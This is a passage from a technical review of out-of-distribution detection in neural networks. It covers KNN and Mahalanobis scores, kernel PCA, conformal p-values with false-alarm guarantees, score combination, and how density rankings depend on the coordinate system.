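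Sun and colleagues also prove that KNN makes the same decisions as a Bayes classifier, which uses the probability that an input is ID. If a share ε of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε)p_in(z) / ((1 − ε)p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)).

The classifier accepts z if this probability is at least some value β. To compute it, one needs p_out, and the theorem assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region of the ID data:

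p_out(z) = c_0 if p_in(z) < c_1, and p_out(z) = 0 otherwise.

The proof replaces p_in by the KNN estimate and sets the boundary c_1 to

t = βεc_0 / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, for example, t = c_0/9. Where the estimated ID density is at least t, the assumed OOD density is zero, so the probability of ID is 1 and the classifier accepts. Where the estimate is below t, substituting p_out = c_0 into Bayes' rule gives a probability below β, so the classifier rejects. It therefore accepts z exactly when p̂_in(z) ≥ t, which is equivalent to

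r_k(z) ≤ (k / (c_b n t))^(1/(m−1)).

A KNN detector with this radius as its threshold makes identical decisions.

Sun and colleagues set the boundary of the OOD region at the detector's threshold to satisfy the theorem. If an engineer moves the threshold, the assumed out-distribution changes too. This is at most a minor weakness, because for any fixed c_1 the likelihood ratio is p_in/c_0 below the boundary and infinite above it, so ranking inputs by ID density is still optimal.

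The constant c_0 matters much more. Suppose two activations have ID densities of 2 and 1 and OOD densities of 10 and 1, and ε is still 0.1. The first is then ID with probability 1.8/2.8, or 64%, and the second with probability 90%. A perfect estimate of the ID density would rank the first as more normal, although it is more than three times as likely to be OOD. This kind of reversal can occur even with unlimited ID data if OOD inputs cluster near the training classes, as near-OOD images do.

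A uniform spread is also very different from what a network produces. A direction drawn uniformly from a 2,048-dimensional sphere is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so its distance from every stored activation is 1.41, give or take 0.02. About half its coordinates are negative. A standard ResNet-50 averages outputs that are never negative, so its penultimate activations have no negative coordinates, and after normalisation no two of them can be more than 1.41 apart. Uniform outliers would be about as far from the stored activations as any activation can be, so they would be easy to detect. Real outliers are harder to detect. On the contrastively trained ImageNet network, KNN accepted 59% of the photographs from Places.

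Sun and colleagues defend the uniform model as a way to avoid strong prior information about OOD data, and describe the theorem as a complement to experiments on a finite set of datasets. The theorem shows that KNN is a sensible choice if OOD activations have no preferred location outside the ID data. But assuming that they are equally likely to fall anywhere is different from having no information about where they fall.

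### Normalisation and contrastive training

The geometry of the activations affected KNN's results more than the estimator did. On the contrastively trained ImageNet network, normalising the activations lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 points to 38.47%, so without normalisation KNN must have accepted nearly every OOD image.

Sun and colleagues explain this by the lengths of the activations, which are larger for ID images than for OOD images. Euclidean distance mixes length with direction:

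‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ.

Two ID activations of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 10 units apart. An OOD activation of length 4 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to one of them is 9.6 units from it, so it is closer than the other ID activation even though its direction is less similar. Normalising the activations to unit length changes the distances to 1.00 for the ID activation and 1.18 for the OOD activation, so the ID activation is now closer.

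Contrastive training reduced KNN's average FPR95 from 30.77% to 11.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.97% to 38.47% on ImageNet. The contrastive loss compares images by the directions of their vectors, so it trains the network to group each class compactly by direction, which suits the KNN score. KNN also beat a Gaussian score with a vision transformer that had no such training, but Sun and colleagues call a compact and normalised feature space the key to the method's success.

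This dependence also appears outside images. *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which applies the same detector to sound recordings, argues that distance-based non-parametric methods succeed because distances between activations are a meaningful way to compare data. Density estimation can't make those distances meaningful, because an estimator takes the coordinates and the distance as given.

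### Other non-parametric scores on the same activations

If KNN's main advantage were that it assumes no named distribution, other non-parametric scores should share that advantage. Sun and colleagues compared KNN with five such scores on CIFAR-10, using the same contrastively trained network. The table also includes the Gaussian score, SSD+, from their main experiment on that network.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
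|---|---|---|
| KNN | 11.07% | 97.93% |
| Gaussian (SSD+) | 16.52% | 97.15% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 37.26% | 83.13% |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | 40.06% | 93.47% |
| One-class support vector machine | 52.27% | 65.16% |
| Isolation forest | 65.49% | 76.98% |
| LODA | 76.38% | 62.59% |

The Gaussian score beat every non-parametric score except KNN, so the absence of a named distribution can't by itself explain KNN's lead. These methods differ in which kinds of outlier they detect best.

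PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most and least. The version in this comparison flags inputs with large components along the directions of least variation. It resembles a Mahalanobis distance restricted to those directions and uses the same mean and covariance, so the label "non-parametric" fits it poorly. It misses OOD inputs that differ from the training data only along a high-variance direction.

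LOF compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Suppose that activations are typically 0.1 apart in one class and 0.5 apart in another. An input 0.3 from the first class is at three times the usual distance for that class, while an input 0.5 from the second is at a normal distance. LOF ranks the first input as more anomalous, while KNN ranks the second as more anomalous because it is further from its neighbours. LOF assumes that each region has its own scale, whereas KNN applies one scale everywhere, which makes false alarms more likely in spread-out classes.

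A one-class support vector machine learns a weighted sum of similarities to training vectors and flags inputs for which the sum is low. Sun and colleagues measured the similarity between an input's vector z and a training vector z_i as exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²), with γ = 1/512. If the vectors had length 1, as in KNN, this similarity could only vary between 0.992 and 1. The sum would then be almost linear in z, and the score would measure little more than how closely z aligns with one average direction of the training vectors. One direction might be enough for a single class, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and Sun and colleagues note that the method was designed for data from one.

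An isolation forest splits the data at random values of single coordinates and assumes that anomalies end up alone after few splits. It therefore detects inputs with extreme individual coordinates more readily than those with an unusual combination of ordinary values. Each tree in this comparison used 256 training vectors, and separating them takes about eight splits along a path, so each path uses only a few of the 512 coordinates. Rotating the activation space would change these scores but not the KNN distances.

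LODA, which came last, projects the data onto random directions, builds a histogram along each and averages the log densities. It detects inputs that are rare in these projections. In high dimensions, random projections tend to mix many coordinates into similar bell-shaped distributions, so an input can be far from every class and still look ordinary in most histograms.

### Kernel PCA

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examine why PCA performs poorly and what KNN does differently. Their PCA score is a reconstruction error. Let μ be the mean activation and let the columns of U be the q directions of greatest variance. The error is

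e(z) = ‖(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)‖,

the distance from z to the flat subspace through μ that those directions span. This assumes that ID activations lie close to the subspace and that OOD activations lie off it. An OOD activation within the subspace has zero error no matter how far it is from the training data.

Kernel PCA maps activations into a new space and applies PCA there, so a flat subspace in the new space can correspond to a curved region in the original one. The kernel is the inner product of two mapped activations, and it determines which activations count as similar. Fang and colleagues observe that the normalisation in KNN is the mapping for the cosine kernel. Because KNN then uses Euclidean distances between the normalised vectors, they add a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²), which depends only on that distance. Despite its name, this kernel doesn't assume that the data are Gaussian.

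They tested these choices on the ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50. Plain PCA had an average FPR95 of 84.41%, and the Gaussian kernel alone had 94.88%, about the same as a random score. The cosine kernel had 58.40% and the cosine-Gaussian combination 48.60%, compared with 53.97% for KNN. Replacing the Gaussian kernel after normalisation gave 62.54% with a Laplacian kernel and 68.01% with a polynomial one, both worse than the cosine kernel alone.

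The Gaussian kernel can represent very complicated shapes, but it failed on unnormalised activations and helped only after normalisation had removed length from the comparison. If the kernel's width parameter γ is too large, almost all activations become dissimilar to each other, which leaves PCA with no structure to find. If γ is too small, the method reverts to ordinary PCA.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the kernels by hand and tuned their parameters carefully. Their method stores about 29 MiB for ImageNet instead of 20 GiB and takes 0.09 milliseconds per image instead of 16. It still requires a modelling choice, but of the kernel instead of the density.

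### Changing the stored activations

A KNN detector also relies on the training activations being good reference points. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some aren't. They examined one coordinate and found stored activations with extreme values that were closer to near-OOD images than to ID images, contrary to the assumption that OOD data are further away.

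Their remedy changes only the stored vectors. For each coordinate, they find the range centred on the training mean that contains a chosen percentage of the training values, and move any stored value outside this range to its nearest end. Suppose a stored value is 3, a new ID image has the value 0.5 and an OOD image has the value 2. The OOD image is closer to the stored value, at a distance of 1 compared with 2.5. If the range ends at 1, the stored value becomes 1 and the ID image is closer, at a distance of 0.5 compared with 1.

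On ImageNet, clipping lowered KNN's FPR95 by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs that Liu and colleagues count as near-OOD. They also applied clipping to NNGuide. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), NNGuide averages the cosine similarities between an input and its closest stored activations, weighting each by that activation's classifier-based score, and multiplies the result by the input's own classifier-based score. Clipping reduced NNGuide's average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 27.9% to 25.3%. On Textures, plain KNN still did better than NNGuide with or without clipping.

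The clipped vectors are no longer a sample from the ID distribution, so the distance to the k-th nearest one no longer estimates p_in, and the theorem of Sun and colleagues doesn't apply. Clipping still improved detection, which suggests that errors in estimating the ID density were not what limited KNN on these images.

Liu and colleagues also reintroduce named distributions in their theoretical analysis. They model each ID coordinate as Gaussian and each OOD coordinate as a skewed normal with a larger spread, then simulate how often an ID vector is closer than an OOD vector to a training vector. Clipping the most extreme 5% of training values increased this probability for every spread and degree of skewness they tried. Their explanation for why clipping should help depends on these distributions, although the detector can run without them.

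### Combining neighbours with a Gaussian

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, bring the Gaussian back into the detector itself. They add a KNN score to a Mahalanobis score, which they expect to contribute most on far-OOD inputs. With m as the number of coordinates, the combined score is

−√m log r_k(z) + log g(v),

where g is a Gaussian density and high values mean ID. The neighbour distance r_k uses normalised penultimate activations. The vector v contains the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer of the network, after a transformation that makes their distributions more symmetrical. To stabilise the covariance of v, they add 1 to each variance on its diagonal.

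The results on the OpenOOD benchmark mostly favour the combination:

| ID data and type of OOD data | KNN AUROC | COMBOOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 90.64% | 91.13% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 92.96% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.18% | 78.76% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 82.40% | 85.86% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 80.81% | 81.38% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 98.01% | 98.44% |

Adding the Mahalanobis component improved KNN except on CIFAR-100 with near-OOD data, where the component had an AUROC of only 70.82% and made KNN worse. The gains may not come from the Gaussian. The component uses values from every activation layer and restores some information about magnitude that normalisation removes, as Rajasekaran and colleagues point out. Another score on the same values might therefore help as much.

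Adding the log densities assumes that the two sets of values are independent. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't determine how to combine the two scores, and they avoid weighting the terms because a user would have to choose the weights ad hoc. But the factor √m is already a weight. The density formula for KNN implies a factor of m − 1 in front of log r_k, which is 2,047 for a ResNet-50, whereas √m is about 45.

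### The case for a weaker assumption

Even so, KNN arguably assumes less than a Gaussian score. Both methods treat inputs in sparse regions as OOD, but the Gaussian score also requires the ID data to have a particular shape. Sun and colleagues make this more modest claim when they credit KNN with "stronger flexibility and generality" and note that it applies even where the activations don't follow a mixture of Gaussians.

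With enough data, the argument is sound, because KNN can adapt to shapes that a Gaussian can't represent. With limited data, each method makes an assumption that the other doesn't. The Mahalanobis score weights each direction using the data, while KNN fixes the weights in advance by using Euclidean distance.

Under the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.01, (2, 0) is fairly ordinary and (0, 0.5) is extremely unlikely. With 20 training points, their typical distances to the nearest neighbour are about 0.3 and 0.4, so KNN barely separates them. With 2,000, the distances are about 0.02 and 0.24, so KNN separates them clearly. The Gaussian score needs far fewer points, because it only requires estimates of two variances. If the data were not Gaussian, KNN could do better.

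The practical gain from the weaker assumption is less certain than the 2022 results suggest. Liu and colleagues also compared KNN with SSD, the Gaussian score, on an ImageNet ResNet-50. On the four OOD datasets that Sun and colleagues had used with their contrastively trained network, KNN averaged 39.5%, close to the original 38.5%, but the Gaussian score averaged 42.3% instead of 63.2%. KNN's lead was therefore about 3 points instead of 25, and on Textures the Gaussian score did better, with 11.2% against KNN's 15.6%. Since KNN's average hardly changed, the two teams probably computed the Gaussian score differently, for instance in how they scaled the activations.

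## Distribution-free control of false alarms

The threshold of 5.99 in the two-dimensional Mahalanobis example accepts 95% of ID inputs only if the activations are Gaussian. An engineer can avoid that assumption by comparing a new input's score with the scores of held-out ID inputs. This comparison limits the false-alarm rate for any score and any distribution of activations. The method comes from conformal inference, a branch of statistics. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies it to outlier detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) extends those results to OOD benchmarks.

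The difference can be large when data are scarce. In the earlier case of 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training vectors, new ID inputs have an average squared distance of about 3,340. The 95% threshold for a Gaussian with a known covariance would be about 2,105, so a detector using it would flag nearly every ID input. A threshold taken from held-out scores would be above 3,340 and would flag about 5% of ID inputs.

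### Computing a conformal p-value

The split version of the method divides the ID data into two parts. The engineer uses the first to build the score, including any means, covariances or stored activations, and then leaves the score unchanged. The second part is the calibration set, and the detector computes a score for each of its n inputs. If a high score means OOD, the conformal p-value of a new input with score s is

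p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the permitted false-alarm rate.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 inputs, and 12 of them have scores at least as high as the new input's. Then p = 13/1000 = 0.013, so the detector flags the new input at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. At the 5% level, it flags any input that scores above the 50th highest calibration input. This is almost the same as the usual rule of accepting 95% of held-out ID inputs.

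Apart from ties, p-values rank inputs in the same order as the scores, so the AUROC stays practically unchanged.

### The rank argument

The proof needs only exchangeability. Assume that the new input is ID and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and that no two scores are equal. Because the engineer built the score without using any of these n + 1 inputs, all (n + 1)! orderings of their scores are equally likely. The new score takes any given position in n! of these orderings, so its rank, counted from the highest, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. This rank is the numerator of p, which gives

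P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the probability is exactly 50/1000. Ties can only raise p, so the inequality still holds. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same counting argument to monitor a model for changes over time.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without it, an input that scores higher than all 19 inputs in a calibration set would have p = 0, even though one ID input in twenty scores that high.

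The proof does not depend on how the activations are distributed, so a Mahalanobis score can have the correct false-alarm rate even if its Gaussian fits the activations badly. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which bases its score on a learned density model, notes that a poorer model should lead to more missed detections but not more false alarms.

### Detecting power comes from the score

The guarantee covers only ID inputs. Suppose a detector gives each image a random score between 0 and 1, regardless of its content. ID and OOD scores then have the same distribution, so at a 5% level the detector flags 5% of each group. It satisfies the guarantee exactly, but its AUROC is 0.5.

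A score that does use the input can be even worse, as in Zhang and Wischik's example of OOD values clustered near zero.

Novello and colleagues observe that every score receives the same conformal guarantee, but only informative scores give useful results. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that no one can guarantee detection power without prior information about the possible out-distributions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates only the false alarms of a robot failure detector, without guaranteeing its detection power, because operators would find a system with frequent false alarms impractical.

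### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The 5% guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, but an engineer usually has only one calibration set. If that set has 999 inputs, the 50th highest score determines the threshold. When the scores have a continuous distribution, the share of ID inputs that score above each calibration input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The realised false-alarm rate is therefore the 50th smallest of 999 independent uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution. This distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half give a rate above 5%.

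Novello and colleagues checked this result on about 530,000 extra images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold at the 10% level, and estimated the realised false alarm rate on the remaining images. The rates closely followed the predicted Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points at this sample size.

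Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration inputs and a target false alarm rate of α, the standard deviation of the realised rate is roughly 1/√(nα) times the target, so stricter targets require more calibration data. At a 1% target, 999 inputs give a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the target. Reducing this to a tenth of the target takes about 10,000 inputs.

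They also construct larger p-values that are valid at every threshold for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The stronger guarantee makes OOD inputs harder to flag.

Novello and colleagues apply the same idea to the AUROC by replacing the measured false-alarm rate with an upper bound that holds with 99% confidence. With near-OOD images, this lowers the AUROC from 90.7% to 89.7% for KNN on CIFAR-10 and from 58.8% to 56.9% for the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-100. They point out that the best method on such benchmarks often leads by only a fraction of a percentage point.

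### False alarms among different kinds of input

Even with a perfectly calibrated threshold, the false-alarm rate can differ between kinds of ID input. All false alarms come from the ID inputs with the highest scores. If the threshold flags 5% of ID inputs, all of them are in the highest-scoring fifth, so the false-alarm rate within that fifth is 25%. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) reports this pattern for a classifier of astronomical spectra.

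An engineer can control the false-alarm rate separately for groups that can be identified before the decision. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) does this for networks that draw boxes around objects. Its illustration has equal numbers of small and large boxes. ID distances are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones. The mean OOD distance is 2 higher in each group.

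A single threshold that accepts 95% of all ID boxes flags 10% of the small ones and almost none of the large ones. It catches about 76% of small OOD boxes and none of the large ones. With a separate threshold for each size, the false-alarm rate is 5% in both groups, and the detector catches about 64% of OOD boxes in each. Ranking boxes within their size group also raises the AUROC from 71% to 92%, because it changes the relative order of boxes from different groups.

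The PLUM detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from normalised activations. It then ranks each box against ID boxes of similar size that match it in whether they touch the image border. With PASCAL-VOC photographs as ID data, PLUM reached AUROCs of 91.5% and 94.5% on two OOD datasets, the highest among the compared methods that used no external model. The guarantee for each group needs no Gaussian assumption, although the distance still uses means and a shared covariance.

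### Testing many inputs with one calibration set

Detectors usually compare many new inputs with the same calibration set, which makes the new inputs' p-values dependent. If the set happens to contain few high scores, all the new p-values tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two ID p-values is 1/(n + 2) for n calibration inputs.

This correlation is tiny, but its effect can add up over a batch. To check whether a batch of m inputs contains any OOD inputs, Fisher's test sums −2 log p over the batch and compares the sum with a threshold derived for independent p-values. Sharing a calibration set of n inputs multiplies the variance of this sum by about 1 + m/n. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the standard deviation doubles. For large samples, Bates and colleagues calculate that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% then rejects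 20.5% of batches that contain only ID inputs.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more robust to this dependence. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. It is designed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged. Bates and colleagues prove that it still does so with a shared calibration set, because the p-values are positively dependent. The proof assumes that the ID inputs are independent, which may not hold for consecutive video frames, and the guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets.

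The false discovery rate matters when anomalies are rare. If only 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector at a 5% level flags about 500 ID inputs, so at most about 1 in 51 flagged inputs is OOD. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human reviewers at a 1% false-positive rate and 750 at 1.5%.

Limiting the false discovery rate for these 10,000 inputs requires a large calibration set. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff reaches 0.001 only for the 100th smallest p-value, so the procedure must flag at least 100 inputs or none. Even if all ten OOD inputs score higher than every calibration input, only about ten ID inputs will too. That makes about 20 inputs with the smallest p-value, so the procedure will probably flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration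 inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and ten inputs with that p-value are enough. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) also finds that calibration set size is much more restrictive when anomalies are rare.

### Combining several scores or layers

A detector can also compute several p-values for one input, for instance from different layers, but flagging the input whenever any of them is below 5% can produce too many false alarms. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates an isolation forest, a local outlier factor and a KNN score separately, each at a 5% level. Its strictest filter accepts only inputs that pass all three. The paper notes that the separate guarantees do not provide a joint guarantee. The combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

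Magesh and colleagues control the combined rate without assuming anything about how the scores depend on each other. They sort the K p-values of one input and flag it if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

The harmonic sum allows for any dependence between the scores. The factor 1 + ε allows for a finite calibration set, so that the guarantee can hold with high probability for a given set, not just on average. A smaller ε makes the test more powerful but requires more calibration data. If ε is ignored, a test with 11 scores at a 10% level flags an input if the smallest p-value is at most 0.3%, or the second smallest is at most 0.6%, and so on up to 3.3% for the largest.

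In their experiments, Magesh and colleagues combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers with the energy score and Gram scores, which measure whether products of a layer's features fall outside the range seen in training. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across four OOD datasets at a false-alarm rate of 10%, with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Score | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
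| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| All scores combined | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

The combination was much more consistent than any of the three scores alone, but adding scores didn't always help. For the DenseNet, with ImageNet photographs as OOD data, Mahalanobis scores from four layers caught 95.2% of the photographs, and adding Gram scores reduced this to 92.8%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses a similar procedure to combine scores for detecting false statements by language models.

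The best way to combine scores depends on how OOD inputs affect them. Magesh and colleagues consider two independent scores that follow standard Gaussians for ID inputs. If OOD inputs raise one score by 1 and lower the other by 1, the distribution of their sum doesn't change, so a detector based on the sum does no better than chance. Summing the scores works better than testing them separately if OOD inputs raise both by 1.

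In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) convert each score to a standard Gaussian scale and explicitly assume that OOD inputs shift the means of all the scores in the same direction by at least a fixed amount. Their likelihood-ratio test outperformed Fisher's method and several other combination methods in their image experiments. If the assumption is wrong, the test may miss OOD inputs, but a threshold calibrated on ID data still controls false alarms.

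### When the ID data drift

Ordinary changes in the ID data can break exchangeability. Suppose ID scores follow a standard Gaussian during calibration, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.645. If a new camera then raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases to 12.6%. A shift of one standard deviation increases it to 26%.

The assumption can also fail from the start. Lee, Park and Kang take their reference boxes from the detector's training images, which they acknowledge may not make them exchangeable with new boxes. They prove that the false-alarm rate in this case is at most α plus an error term. This term is the largest amount by which the reference scores underestimate how often ID boxes have scores as extreme as those near the threshold. The bound always holds, but checking that the error is small requires fresh ID data.

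Monitoring the p-values can reveal some changes, because exchangeable ID inputs produce uniform p-values, but uniform p-values don't prove exchangeability. For example, suppose inputs follow a Gaussian with mean zero and the score is the distance from zero. If all negative inputs then disappear, the distances keep the same distribution and the p-values remain uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change can go unnoticed in this way even when the score uses full knowledge of the original distribution.

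If the change is known, weighted conformal p-values can correct for it. Each calibration input receives a weight w, the density of its features in use divided by their density during calibration. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) gives the formula

p = (sum of w over calibration inputs scoring at least s + w_new) / (sum of w over all calibration inputs + w_new).

Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the data during calibration but 50% in use. Each night photograph then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime one has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. The calibration set contains 99 night photographs and 900 daytime ones, so its total weight is 495 + 500 = 995. If a new night photograph has 12 calibration scores at least as high as its own, all from night photographs, its p-value is (60 + 5)/(995 + 5) = 0.065. Without weights, the p-value would be 0.013, and the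 detector would flag the photograph at a 5% level.

The correction assumes that only the frequency of night photographs has changed, not the photographs themselves. It also requires that every kind of ID input seen in use had some chance of appearing during calibration, a condition that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states explicitly. If all the calibration photographs were taken by day, no weighting could make them represent photographs taken at night.

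Large weights also make it harder to flag an input. The smallest possible p-value for a new night photograph is 5/1000, five times the unweighted minimum. A randomised version removes this lower limit, but its result depends partly on a random draw. The weights are usually unknown, so an engineer has to estimate them from data, for instance with a density model. If that model is wrong, the false-alarm rate may be wrong too. Weighting can therefore bring back the dependence on a distributional model that the unweighted method avoids.

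## Why every ranking of inputs implies a model of outliers

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms for any score, so an engineer can't use calibration to decide which score to use. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that ranking inputs by their ID density isn't neutral, although that density depends on the ID data alone. Even with a perfect estimate of the density, the ranking depends on the coordinates in which the designer records the inputs.

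### Changing the coordinates

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a transformation stretches or compresses the space. If z = f(x) for an invertible function f, the two densities satisfy

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The size of its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume near x.

Suppose X lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The inputs 0.2 and 0.9 then have densities 0.4 and 1.8, so a density detector ranks 0.2 as more anomalous. If we instead record each input as z = x⁴, we divide the density by the derivative 4x³ and get 1/(2x²), which is 12.5 for the first input and about 0.62 for the second. The order has reversed, although x and z carry the same information and both densities are exact. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector that uses x flags inputs below 0.224, while the detector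 that uses z flags inputs for which x is above 0.975.

With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so it does not rank the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh point out that, under weak conditions, such a transformation exists in any number of dimensions. It replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it.

A change of coordinates can also produce any ranking one likes. Let s(x) be a continuous score that stays above some positive number. Le Lan and Dinh keep every coordinate except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

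∫₀^(x_D) p_X(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt.

This expands volume by a factor of p_X/s, so the new density is p_X/(p_X/s) = s. In the example, choosing s = 1/(2x²) gives the integral of 4t³, which is x⁴.

A linear transformation expands volume by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves the order of the densities. In high dimensions, though, slight nonlinearity is enough to change that order. If a transformation of a 2,048-dimensional space stretches the region around one point by 1% more in every direction than the region around another, the first point's density falls by a factor of about 700 million relative to the second's, or about 20 in natural log units. The log density of a Gaussian in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of only 32 among its own samples. The effect is smaller if the data vary in fewer directions.

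Ranking inputs by density in their default coordinates can also conflict with human judgement. Le Lan and Dinh constructed a distribution of pixel colours in which about 99.9% of pixels are shades of black, 0.1% are white and 0.01% are a dark grey just outside the black range. The black pixels spread over 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. A detector that uses the exact density flags the grey pixels, which look almost black, before the white ones.

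Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an invertible change of coordinates should not alter which inputs count as anomalies. Density ranking violates this principle, whereas classification satisfies it because a perfect classifier can undo the change and assign the same labels.

### The outlier model behind a density

The likelihood ratio satisfies the principle because a change of coordinates divides p_in and p_out by the same determinant, which cancels. Suppose OOD inputs in the example are uniform in x, so p_out = 1 and the ratios at 0.2 and 0.9 are 0.4 and 1.8. After the change to z = x⁴, p_out becomes 1/(4x³), which is about 31.3 and 0.34 at these points. Dividing the new values of p_in, 12.5 and 0.62, by these gives 0.4 and 1.8 again.

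Ranking by p_in alone is the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio with a constant p_out, so it is the best possible ranking if outliers are uniform in the chosen coordinates. But outliers uniform in z have density 4x³ in x, so most of them lie near 1. Ranking by the density of x has an AUROC of 0.67 against outliers uniform in x and 0.33 against outliers uniform in z. When ranking by the density of z, the two values are swapped.

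Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) made this dependence part of their definition of an anomaly in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They measure the density h of the normal data relative to a known reference distribution µ, and call x anomalous if h(x) is at most a threshold ρ. In their words, "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ". They note that Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and k-nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly take µ to be uniform. The parametric and non-parametric methods thus share this uniform outlier model, which Sun and colleagues state explicitly in their KNN theorem.

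Steinwart and colleagues then turn the detection of low density into a classification problem. Draw a share s = 1/(1 + ρ) of inputs from the normal data and the rest from µ. The probability that an input x came from the normal data is

s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. In the example, with µ uniform in x and a false-alarm rate of 5%, ρ is about 0.45 and s about 0.69. The density detector makes the same decisions as an ideal classifier that expects 31% of its inputs to be uniform outliers. This equivalence also justifies the common practice of training a classifier to separate the data from artificial outliers, provided that the outliers come from µ.

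Ranking images by their density under the ID distribution, p_in, implicitly models outliers as uniform noise, which is a poor model for images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, and prove that this happens exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, uniform noise has density 1, so an ideal discriminator between ID images and noise computes p_in/(p_in + λ), where λ is the number of noise images per ID image. This increases with p_in, so it ranks images exactly as the density does. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect that learning to tell photographs from uniform noise would help much in detecting photographs of other classes.

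They caution that the equivalence holds only for ideal solutions. With finite data, a density model and a discriminator can have different inductive biases, and either may approach its ideal solution extremely slowly. The uniform model therefore shows what a density detector would be best at, but not how well a particular detector will perform after training on a million images.

### Any score as a likelihood ratio

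Many scores aren't estimates of density, but one can still find an out-distribution for which each is optimal. Zhang and Wischik do this for the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, H(x), which is high when the classifier is undecided. Flagging high entropy is the likelihood-ratio test against

p_out(x) ∝ e^(H(x)) p_in(x).

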